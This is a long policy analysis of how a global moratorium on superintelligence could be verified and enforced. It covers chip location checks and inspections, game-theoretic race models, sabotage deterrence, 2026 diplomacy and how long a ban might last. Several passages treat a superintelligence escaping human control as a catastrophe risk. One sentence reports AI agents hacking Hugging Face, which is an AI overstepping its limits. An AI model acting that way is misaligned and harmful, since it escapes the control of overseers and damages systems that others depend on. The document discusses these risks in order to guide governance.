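*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) found that most of the methods it examined would need years of research before they could be used. It still judged that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement very soon, given enough political will and some cooperation from the inspected countries, though at first they would have to rely more on people than on devices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now but labour-intensive.

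Location checks show roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message from a trusted server. The chip signs the reply with a key that no other chip has. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, and several servers in different places can narrow the area. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), manufacturers could add such checks through a software update. The Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. But owners can decline to install an update, and Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips could resist tampering by a government. According to *5G CATS* (2026), existing schemes only report a chip's location, so an exporter, regulator or inspector still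 has to act on the report.

MIRI's treaty provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the United States and China could each veto inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected state no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though no state has ever requested one. To make up for the veto, the United States and China would each also use their own intelligence agencies to verify compliance, and the treaty would forbid parties from interfering with one another's satellites. Intelligence may convince the government that collected it, but other countries cannot easily check it.

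Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Some governments might object that this pays their citizens to betray them. The results would depend on how many people knew about a secret project and how loyal they were. The staff of the Soviet biological weapons programme kept quiet for years, but AI researchers might speak up sooner if they believed the project could kill their families.

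Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent kinds of check, so that one may catch a violation that another misses. The three that governments could use soonest are whistleblowing, staff interviews and intelligence gathering, but all three work less well against a small and loyal team, so they may fail together.

Ord thinks people give up on verification after too little thought. His example is from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce the number of bombers that could reach each other's territory, and each needed proof that the other had done so. As Ord tells it, someone eventually thought of sawing the bombers in half on the runway and dragging the halves apart with tractors, so the other side's spy planes could see them. He suggests that the United States and China could destroy equal amounts of computing power in a similar way.

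Each side might accept the loss because its rival was losing just as much. But matched destruction proves only how many chips are gone. With bombers, each side could also estimate how many the other had left, because bombers are large and stand on airfields. A country with 50,000 hidden chips would still have them afterwards, and they would make up a larger share of the world's remaining computing power.

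### Models that people have already released

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training), nobody can recall them or stop people from running the model on their own machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have published the weights of many of them.

The treaty would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models, so 16 chips would reach it in about six months instead of five years. The 16-chip line therefore protects much less against improved versions of old models than against new ones. Inspecting data centres would not be enough if a developer released a model that was dangerous merely to run.

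### Checking research

Inspectors can count chips, but they have no comparable way to account for ideas. Anyone might have an idea, it is easy to copy, and it may exist only in a researcher's head. Small experiments also leave little trace. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations took fewer than 8 H100 chips to develop, and MIRI's treaty would let people keep 16 unregistered.

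Researchers eventually need more computing power to test their ideas, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. These larger experiments give inspectors another chance to notice forbidden work, since inspectors would read the code of every declared training run above 10²² FLOP. They would suspect restricted research if a run used a method outside the treaty's approved list, or if a model performed much better than the approved methods would be expected to produce.

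Governments might have to monitor AI companies and researchers, and Scher lists 28 possible measures. Full-time auditors could work inside companies that used to develop frontier AI, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI program could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would keep trade secrets from human inspectors. Authorities could also monitor researchers' work computers, require them to register their plans, interview them, and search offices and files with a warrant from an international judge. Scher also lists lie detectors, but acknowledges that scientists have not established that they work reliably for screening.

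The number of people to watch is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, though about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Most researchers would probably obey the law. Scher's guess, which he calls speculative, is that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If he is right, progress in methods would slow greatly but not stop.

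Monitoring scientists will also reveal less as AI systems do more of the research, and software is much easier to copy and conceal than a person. But monitoring an AI system intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than doing the same to a person.

### Secrecy and civil liberties

Anyone training a model above 10²² FLOP under MIRI's treaty would have to show the technical body all the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. The inspectors could not take data away, but they could still learn trade secrets by reading it. The United States rejected inspections of biological laboratories in 2001 partly to protect commercial and military secrets, and AI companies have far more money at stake. Military data centres would be even harder to inspect. The treaty would allow more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors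 at sensitive sites, although rivals would be most suspicious of those sites.

The register of data centres would also be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage, because other countries could more easily disable the chips of a government that broke the treaty. Military leaders might see it as a good reason not to sign. The Soviet Union objected to the inspections proposed in 1946 for the same reason.

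The checks on research would affect many people who had broken no law. Governments would keep track of where scientists worked, question them about their projects and forbid them to publish some of their results. American law already treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech, so a similar rule for AI would probably be challenged in court.

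Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous to liberty, because perhaps ten people or fewer would control the first superintelligence, if anyone could. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency as safeguards. Their argument will persuade people who expect someone to build superintelligence soon, but others will see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection from a speculative danger.

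Baker and colleagues would reduce the intrusion by checking only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so inspectors would deal mostly with large companies and governments. MIRI's 16-chip threshold would also cover start-ups and university departments, and its research limits would apply to individual scientists. If training methods keep improving, a threshold of thousands of chips will be too high, and governments will have to accept either more surveillance or less certainty that others are complying.

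## Why states would join, stay or defect

Inspectors can tell a government whether its rivals are complying with a moratorium, but the government also needs a reason to comply itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that governments would have strong reasons to cheat, because a country a few months behind in AI might never catch up. Each party to a treaty would therefore want to break it before the others did. In an August 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher quotes Aschenbrenner and replies that the temptation to cheat depends on how likely a superintelligence is to escape control.

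### A game between two states

Suppose two equally capable states must each decide whether to build a superintelligence or refrain. The following numbers are illustrative and stand for how much a government values each outcome:

- If both refrain, each gets 6.
- If one builds alone and stays in control, it gets 10 and the other gets 0.
- If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, so each expects 5 as long as the winner stays in control.
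- If the first superintelligence escapes control, both get −100.

Let q be the probability of an escape. A state that builds alone can expect:

10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 10 − 110q

Building alone pays only if this exceeds 6, so q must be below 4/110, or about 3.6 per cent.

If the rival is already building, the state's expected payoff is −100q if it refrains and 5 − 105q if it builds. Building is better for any q below 100 per cent, because a catastrophe would hit the state either way and it can win only if it builds.

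| The state's choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff to the state if q is 1% | Payoff to the state if q is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain | Refrain | 6 | 6 |
| Build | Refrain | 8.9 | −1 |
| Build | Build | 3.95 | −5.5 |
| Refrain | Build | −1 | −10 |

At 1 per cent the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by building, whether or not its rival does, so both build and get 3.95 when they would have got 6 if both had refrained. At 10 per cent it is an assurance game (also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma), in which each state wants to refrain if it is sure the other will. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is a race, because neither state wants to be the only one to stop.

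Nobody knows q, so each government acts on its own estimate, and the less worried government in effect decides for both. If one government puts q at 1 per cent and the other at 10 per cent, the first builds. The second then expects −5.5 from building and −10 from refraining, so it builds too, although it would have kept an agreement.

Some people who run AI companies estimate a risk well above the threshold. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, according to the philosophy teacher's post. President Trump, whose estimate matters more for a treaty, described the technology in November 2026 as "almost completely good", with some "bad elements", VOA reported.

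The threshold also depends on the values a government assigns to the outcomes:

threshold = (sole possession − restraint) ÷ (sole possession + cost of catastrophe)

| Assumption | q above which restraint can be stable |
|---|---|
| The values above | 3.6% |
| Catastrophe costs 1,000 instead of 100 | 0.4% |
| Mutual restraint is worth 9 instead of 6 | 0.9% |
| Mutual restraint is worth 1 instead of 6 | 8.2% |
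| Sole possession is worth 100 instead of 10 | 47% |

The last row helps explain a disagreement. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety campaigners whom the post also quotes, claims that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, that would be true only if the gain from winning were greater than the loss from a catastrophe. Most people would not value winning that much, but one reader of the post pointed out that a leader might if he expected superintelligence to save him from dying of old age.

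### How much trust restraint needs

The payoff for losing the race does not appear in the threshold formula, because a state cannot lose a race that its rival has not entered. It does affect how sure a state must be that its rival is refraining. If p is the probability that the rival refrains, then refraining is the better choice when:

p × (110q − 4) > (1 − p) × (5 − 5q)

A government that puts q at 4 per cent needs to be 92 per cent sure that its rival will comply. The required confidence falls to 39 per cent if q is 10 per cent, and to 18 per cent if q is 20 per cent. If losing to a rival's superintelligence were worth −20 instead of 0, the required confidence at q = 10 per cent would rise from 39 to 66 per cent. Aschenbrenner's fear of falling behind is therefore a good reason to demand thorough inspections, but it does not by itself make an agreement impossible.

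These results assume that two projects are no more dangerous than one. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares this assumption with the opposite one, that each project adds an independent risk. With independent risks and the payoffs used here, a state would still join a race if q were below about 4.8 per cent. Above that, it would refrain even if its rival built, because the danger added by a second project would outweigh the benefit. Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between the two assumptions.

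Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also conclude that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma. They warn that superintelligence could escape control, cause a war, or disrupt a state's own political system. Root (2026), at the think tank RAND, found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND report, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, also takes account of the returns that states earn from AI during the race, which give them a reason to continue even if they never reach superintelligence.

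Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race between two states in which one can start ahead. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. They then calculate how harmful a loss of control would have to be, relative to the value of winning safely, for a state to choose to pause. In a winner-takes-all race between equal states, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas imply that each state would pause if the other did once the harm exceeded about 1.6 times the value of winning. Above about 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

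If one state is well ahead, there is also a range of costs at which the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader will probably win anyway, so it has little reason to cut corners, while the laggard may see taking risks as its only chance.

The paper is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute. It also models a temporary pause, after which one of the states safely develops superintelligence. The result therefore supports a temporary pause better than a permanent ban, under which no state ever gains the benefits of superintelligence. States will keep a permanent ban only if they find a world without superintelligence attractive in itself.

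A state's reasons for staying in a treaty can also weaken. Suppose that research during the halt convinced a government that it could control a superintelligence, and its estimate of q fell from 10 per cent to 2. The assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma again, and the government would want to build before its rival did. The parties to a conditional prohibition could respond by lifting the ban together, but a permanent ban has no procedure for that, so progress on safety could cause the treaty to collapse.

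### Detection and punishment

Penalties can deter a government that does not fear superintelligence. Suppose that others have a probability d of detecting a secret project and stopping it in time. The cheating state then goes back to the 6 it had before, minus a penalty F. Cheating does not pay if:

d × F > (1 − d) × (4 − 110q)

A government that puts q at 1 per cent expects to gain 2.9 by building undetected. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, any penalty above 2.9 deters it. If inspections are weaker and the chance is only 20 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 11.6, which is more than sole possession is worth.

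It is hard to find anyone who could impose such a punishment on the United States or China. Washington's most obvious economic weapon against China is restricting the supply of AI chips, which it already does. The Straits Times reported that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The best chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's H200. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while China tried to build its own supply.

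A threat to cut off chips is weaker against a state that has already lost access to most of them and is learning to do without them. The United States could instead offer to relax its export controls in return for compliance. But the extra chips would make it easier for that state to break out of the moratorium later, so inspectors would have to track them.

China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It did so in 2025 in response to American tariffs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Netherlands could in principle deny the United States chipmaking machines, and Taiwan could deny it chips, but both depend on American military protection. Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, so a state considering cheating may doubt that its trading partners would keep them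 up for long.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that states could deter one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they predict that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected to lose its project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that a superpower would probably threaten sabotage anyway and that the right safeguards could make deterrence stable.

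An advantage of MAIM is that rivals need not trust each other. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies two key assumptions, that rivals can recognise a dangerous project in time and that stopping it would prevent superintelligence. Recognising the threat is simpler in nuclear deterrence because nobody can mistake a nuclear attack for ordinary business, whereas a training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like the one before it. If the states have not agreed on limits, one may attack a project that the other considers harmless. MIRI's draft treaty would permit similar attacks, but it would set the limits beforehand.

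States would also try to make their projects harder to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. A government would then have to choose between accepting its rival's superintelligence and starting a war.

The LessWrong post *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* also objects that superintelligence offers a potentially infinite reward, so states will pursue it even under threat of attack. This argument assumes most of its conclusion. If human extinction counts as infinitely bad, the same calculation gives no answer.

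Ord warns those who want their own country to win the AI race that a rival might attack to prevent it. If the United States were about to obtain a technology that could disable China's nuclear weapons or overthrow its government, he argues, China would have a strong incentive to strike first. He compares such a technology to a missile shield good enough to make an opponent's arsenal useless. Plans to win the race often ignore how the other side would respond on seeing them succeed.

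In the game between two states, a 3.6 per cent chance of provoking a nuclear war would cancel the whole gain from building alone if such a war also had a payoff of −100. This holds even for a government that sees no danger in the AI itself.

Ord's argument is strongest if the approach to superintelligence is visible and sudden. If American AI improved a little every month, Chinese leaders might never see an obvious moment to start a war that could destroy their own country. They might also doubt that an attack would stop the project. A moratorium would not remove the danger of a first strike, since a government that suspected a secret project would feel the same pressure to attack.

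### Companies and countries outside a treaty

Companies do most AI development, and their interests differ from those of their governments. Shareholders receive much of the profit from a stronger model but bear only a small part of the harm if it goes wrong, so a company may accept a risk that is too high for the country.

Even so, some executives sound like players in an assurance game. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. In September, Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for slower development. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted to go ahead at full speed, Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reported.

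Conitzer uses a story to explain why people might keep building something they consider too dangerous. Two neighbours share a house that may be extremely flammable, and both like candles. If one neighbour lights candles, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark, because a fire would burn down the whole house anyway. Both would prefer that neither lit any. He suggests that they reached this outcome gradually, because they used to light tiny candles, which were safe, and kept up the habit when only huge ones were on sale. AI companies may likewise be continuing a competition that began when their products were much weaker.

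A government can stop all the AI companies on its territory at once by passing one law. Its willingness to do so depends partly on domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues point out that a ruling party has to win the next election, which may lead it to favour short-term gains over the country's long-term interest. A government may find a halt especially hard to defend if the country's economy relies on AI investment.

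Most countries could not build a superintelligence soon, with or without a treaty. They could still weaken a moratorium by hosting companies that wanted to escape it. While members held back, a country that stayed out would be as safe as they were, and it could earn money by hosting data centres to replace those they had closed. Members could make staying out less attractive by selling chips only to one another and sharing the benefits of permitted AI.

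An agreement also becomes more fragile as more countries become able to break it, even if the payoffs stay the same. In the game above, a state that puts q at 10 per cent needs to be at least 39.1 per cent sure that nobody else will build. If it has nine capable rivals and is 90 per cent sure that each won't build, independently of the others, it can be only 38.7 per cent sure (0.9⁹) that none of them will, which is slightly less than it needs.

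### Diplomacy to December 2026

Neither the American nor the Chinese government supports a ban on superintelligence. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November. Trump then said, according to CBS News, that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a state with a large lead has less to gain by taking risks. But Trump sees the lead as something to use, and said in November that "whoever wins SI [super intelligence] wins".

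Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

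The understanding is about who makes decisions in war. Either country could keep to it while building a superintelligence, as long as a person approved each major attack. Bessent said that it had nothing to do with the competition over AI, in which the United States "must stay ahead".

China's public position sounds more favourable to limits. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi did not propose a halt. According to Roussel and colleagues, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment. A country that is behind may support limits partly because they would slow the leader, which is how Trump interprets China's motives.

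Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". But after Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). This leaves room for some agreement with China, but a ban on superintelligence would wipe out much of the value that investors now expect.

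In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a Norwegian and Finnish call for the control of frontier models (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). Aguirre welcomed the declarations but wanted countries to impose licences, liability and an immediate halt to recursive self-improvement.

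The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said that the framework would not be a treaty or a regulation. The summit did not discuss military uses. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

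Middle powers, which have large economies but do not lead in AI, may have more influence as customers than as diplomats. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union should let AI companies into their markets only if the companies submit to safety tests and independent audits. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their proposal, which also calls for international red lines and looks ahead to a summit in Geneva in June 2027. At Bridgetown, President Macron of France likewise argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call, according to dpa-AFX.

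Losing these markets would be costly for companies. But a rule about products would not stop a company from training a superintelligence for its own use.

Lord Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, has called for a moratorium led by Britain. Lord Browne, a fellow member and former defence secretary, wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a global ban. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argues that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. This is true, but governments racing to build it expect to control it. A coalition without the United States and China would also leave out the two countries most likely to build superintelligence.

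Americans voted in midterm elections on 3 November. The Future of Life Institute responded to the Senate results with a statement called "The pro-human movement is winning", though a campaign group's headline is weak evidence that voters cared about AI. The elections had no immediate effect on the law, because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, said in late November that a ban on superintelligence "can't wait until 2027". Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto bills, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The United States also cannot join a treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate and a president willing to ratify it.

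| Step | What it would do | What a ban would also need |
|---|---|---|
| US–China channel, September | Let the two governments discuss AI incidents | A limit on development |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November | Keep humans involved in major military decisions | A limit on what either side may build |
| Norwegian and Finnish call | Commit its signatories politically to control of frontier AI | A binding prohibition |
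| Bridgetown call | Start work on a shared framework for managing risk | A treaty that forbids something |
| Middle-power market rules | Keep untested products out of large markets | Rules for models that companies never sell |

### Whether a disaster would help

Ord expects the danger to become easier to see. People now have to extrapolate from weaker systems, but if progress is gradual, leaders will eventually be able to see what existing AI can do. He thinks self-preservation may persuade them where abstract arguments did not, once they believe their own families and countries are in danger. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that deadly mistakes by military AI would recur until a "catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

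Smaller shocks have already changed what governments say. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a UN scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". According to Gill, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that autumn's General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. So far, governments have issued declarations but have not agreed to binding limits.

A disaster could also intensify the race. Bessent blames Chinese models for AI-based attacks and concludes that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. After such an attack, a government sees that AI is a powerful weapon and becomes more eager to have the best one.

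Suppose a disaster raises a government's estimate of q from 1 to 10 per cent. If nothing else changes, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, and an agreement becomes possible. But if the disaster also raises the value of sole possession from 10 to 30, the threshold for q rises to about 18 per cent, so the government still wants to build.

The effect of an AI disaster on support for a moratorium would depend on what people thought had happened. An AI that escaped from its makers and harmed their own country would be the best evidence that nobody can control such systems. Rivals might still blame carelessness and assume they would do better. If an AI harmed another country, the victims might call it an attack while its makers called it an accident, and the two governments could draw opposite lessons.

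In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, founder of ControlAI, argues against waiting for "another warning shot". A disaster large enough to change minds in both Washington and Beijing might also be too large to recover from. Even governments that prefer to wait have reason to prepare a treaty and test inspection methods now, because public alarm could fade before diplomats finish drafting it.

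## How long a moratorium could last

A permanent moratorium would have to outlast the leaders, companies and scientists who first agreed to it, and a government that signs one cannot ensure that its successors will support it. Its durability can be expressed as a hazard rate, which is the probability that it fails in a given year if it has lasted until then. It fails if the agreement collapses or if someone breaks it by building an AI above the threshold. A deliberate decision by the parties to lift the moratorium also counts as failure if it was meant to be permanent, but not if it was meant to be temporary.

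### Small risks over long periods

If the hazard rate h is the same every year, the chance of lasting n years is:

(1 − h)ⁿ

| Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 30 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.003% | Practically none |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

A moratorium with a 1 per cent risk of failing each year would probably fail within a century. H.F., a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, once asked why humanity could not do without human-level AI for more than 10,000 years. A moratorium would need a yearly risk of about 0.001 per cent to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long. By January 2024, H.F. no longer thought it realistic to stall technological progress permanently.

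A conditional prohibition may not need to last nearly as long. Yudkowsky thought the science of safe superintelligence could easily take thirty years, and a regime with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year would have about a three in four chance of lasting that long.

The hazard also depends on how many parties can break the agreement. Suppose ten countries could build a superintelligence, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. The hazard for the whole regime is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 per cent a year.

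### What the precedents can show

Nobody has confirmed the birth of a human clone in the 29 years since scientists announced Dolly the sheep. The hazard might therefore seem close to zero, but 29 years is too short a record to establish that. A standard way to find an upper limit is to ask how high the hazard could be before an unbroken record had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

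| Record | Years without a failure | Upper limit on the yearly hazard (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmed human clone since Dolly | 29 | 9.8% |
| No confirmed human clone since the first macaques cloned by Dolly's method | 8 | 31% |
| No withdrawal from the Biological Weapons Convention | 51 | 5.7% |

The true hazards may be far lower than these limits. But the cloning record cannot rule out a hazard of 9.8 per cent, and a norm with that hazard would almost certainly fail within a century. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take an unbroken record of 298 years, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 years.

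The formula assumes that the hazard is the same every year. For cloning it probably was not, because hardly anyone could have cloned a person in 1997. The record since January 2018, when researchers announced the cloned macaques, may be a fairer test, but it is too short for us to learn much from it.

The biological weapons figure measures only whether the treaty remained in force. Compliance failed almost at once, since the Soviet Union began to enlarge its programme before the treaty took effect. Counting withdrawals in 1985 would not have revealed this. A ban on superintelligence could fail in the same way if one party secretly built one while every party remained in the treaty.

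An upper limit is not a best guess. One way to get a best guess is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician. It begins by treating every hazard between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely, then adjusts for the record so far. After n years without a failure, the chance of lasting another m years is:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

The rule gives a 23 per cent chance (30/130) of another century without a confirmed clone, and a 34 per cent chance (52/152) of another century without a withdrawal from the biological treaty. Its starting assumption is pessimistic, because it gives a new regime only an even chance of surviving its first year. But the rule captures a real effect, which is that fragile regimes tend to fail early. A regime that has already lasted fifty years is therefore probably sturdier than average, even if nobody has strengthened it.

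### What would make a halt harder to keep

As training gets cheaper, more companies, and eventually private individuals, could afford to break a moratorium. The price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, according to *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. If a forbidden training run cost $1 billion when the moratorium began, it would cost $167 million after ten years and $28 million after twenty at the slower rate, or $3.3 million and about $11,000 at the faster rate. These figures leave out better training methods, which have cut the computation needed for a given ability about threefold a year.

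*Deconfusing pauses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends this argument to science in general. If other science and technology kept advancing, human-level AI would become steadily easier to build, and governments would need ever more restrictive measures to prevent this, unless they stopped scientific progress altogether. The post therefore favours a moratorium of years or decades, but only if it eventually ends.

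Computing power could also accumulate during the halt, creating a compute overhang, because companies would keep buying chips for permitted uses such as running existing models. If the total power of the world's AI chips doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. A developer that violated the moratorium with a large share of those chips could finish a forbidden training run quickly, leaving other countries little time to respond.

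A breakout could also skip the levels of ability in between. Ord told 80,000 Hours that societies had muskets before machine guns and slow cars before fast ones, which let them learn from the harm done at each stage. He was discussing recursive self-improvement, but a breakout with a decade's worth of extra chips would also remove that chance to learn.

A large overhang is avoidable. AI chips last only a few years, so the stock would level off if factories made the same number each year, though newer chips might be faster. Ord suggests extending restrictions to the few companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment. He also proposes matched destruction of chips, which would reduce the stock. He thinks it would be better still if the United States and China handed the chips to an international organisation for humanitarian work. This would be less wasteful, but a government that left the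 treaty might try to seize the chips.

A halt would also give slower developers time to catch up, because the leaders would have to stop at the threshold while everyone else could keep improving until they reached it. Ord worries that many actors would end up just below the threshold, ready to race as soon as the halt was lifted. Each of them would also increase the chance that the halt would collapse in any given year.

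Governments also change. A century contains 25 American presidential terms. If there were a 2 per cent chance in each term that the president withdrew from the treaty, the United States would have about a 60 per cent chance of staying in for the whole century, before counting any risk from other countries. Ord thinks a moratorium could provoke a backlash. Success might make one more likely, because voters who had never seen a dangerous superintelligence would notice what they had given up more easily than what the moratorium had prevented.

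### What would make it easier

Ord also describes how the hazard could fall. People might come to see a long moratorium as normal, and investors would have less reason to fund speculative projects that could never legally be finished. AI companies could build their businesses on permitted systems, and some might come to support the ban because a superintelligence would make their products obsolete.

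Expertise can disappear too. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons could in a sense be uninvented, because designers rely partly on practical know-how that they pass on in person and that would die out if nobody used it. Frontier AI developers also rely on such know-how, but much of what they know is in code and published papers, and newcomers can use existing models to learn it. If smaller training runs remained legal, engineers would keep many of the relevant skills.

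The institutions enforcing a moratorium could become entrenched. After twenty years, an inspection agency would have experienced staff who knew which kinds of cheating to look for, reliable records of where AI chips were, and a budget that its employees wanted to protect.

When the hazard changes from year to year, the chance that a moratorium lasts is the product of its chances of surviving each year. The table compares three hypothetical regimes.

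| Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Starts at 0.1%, doubles every decade | 99% | 65% | Practically none | None |
| Starts at 5%, halves every decade | 68% | 48% | 47% | 47% |

The regime with a starting annual risk of failure of 5 per cent is at first fifty times as likely to fail as the one that starts at 0.1 per cent. But it is the only one of the three with a realistic chance of lasting 1,000 years, because its annual risk falls so fast that the sum over all years is limited. A slower fall might not be enough, since the annual risk also falls under Laplace's rule, but the chance of lasting still approaches zero over time.

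A halt that limited only training would probably become more likely to collapse each year, since chips and methods would keep improving. Growing acceptance of the halt would have to offset these improvements, which compound every year. A halt that also restricted chip production and research might become easier to keep for several decades, but governments would have to maintain those restrictions for just as long.

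### How treaties end

Governments seldom leave treaties. Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counted about 1,500 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, examined about 200 withdrawals from international organisations since 1945. It found that states were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members and when other states had already left, and that nationalism was not the main cause.

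Recent withdrawals from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines fit both findings. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland joined when an invasion seemed unlikely, but all gave notice in 2025, citing the threat from Russia. A calculation that treats each country's decision as independent can therefore make a treaty look more stable than it is, because one frightening event may lead several members to leave at once.

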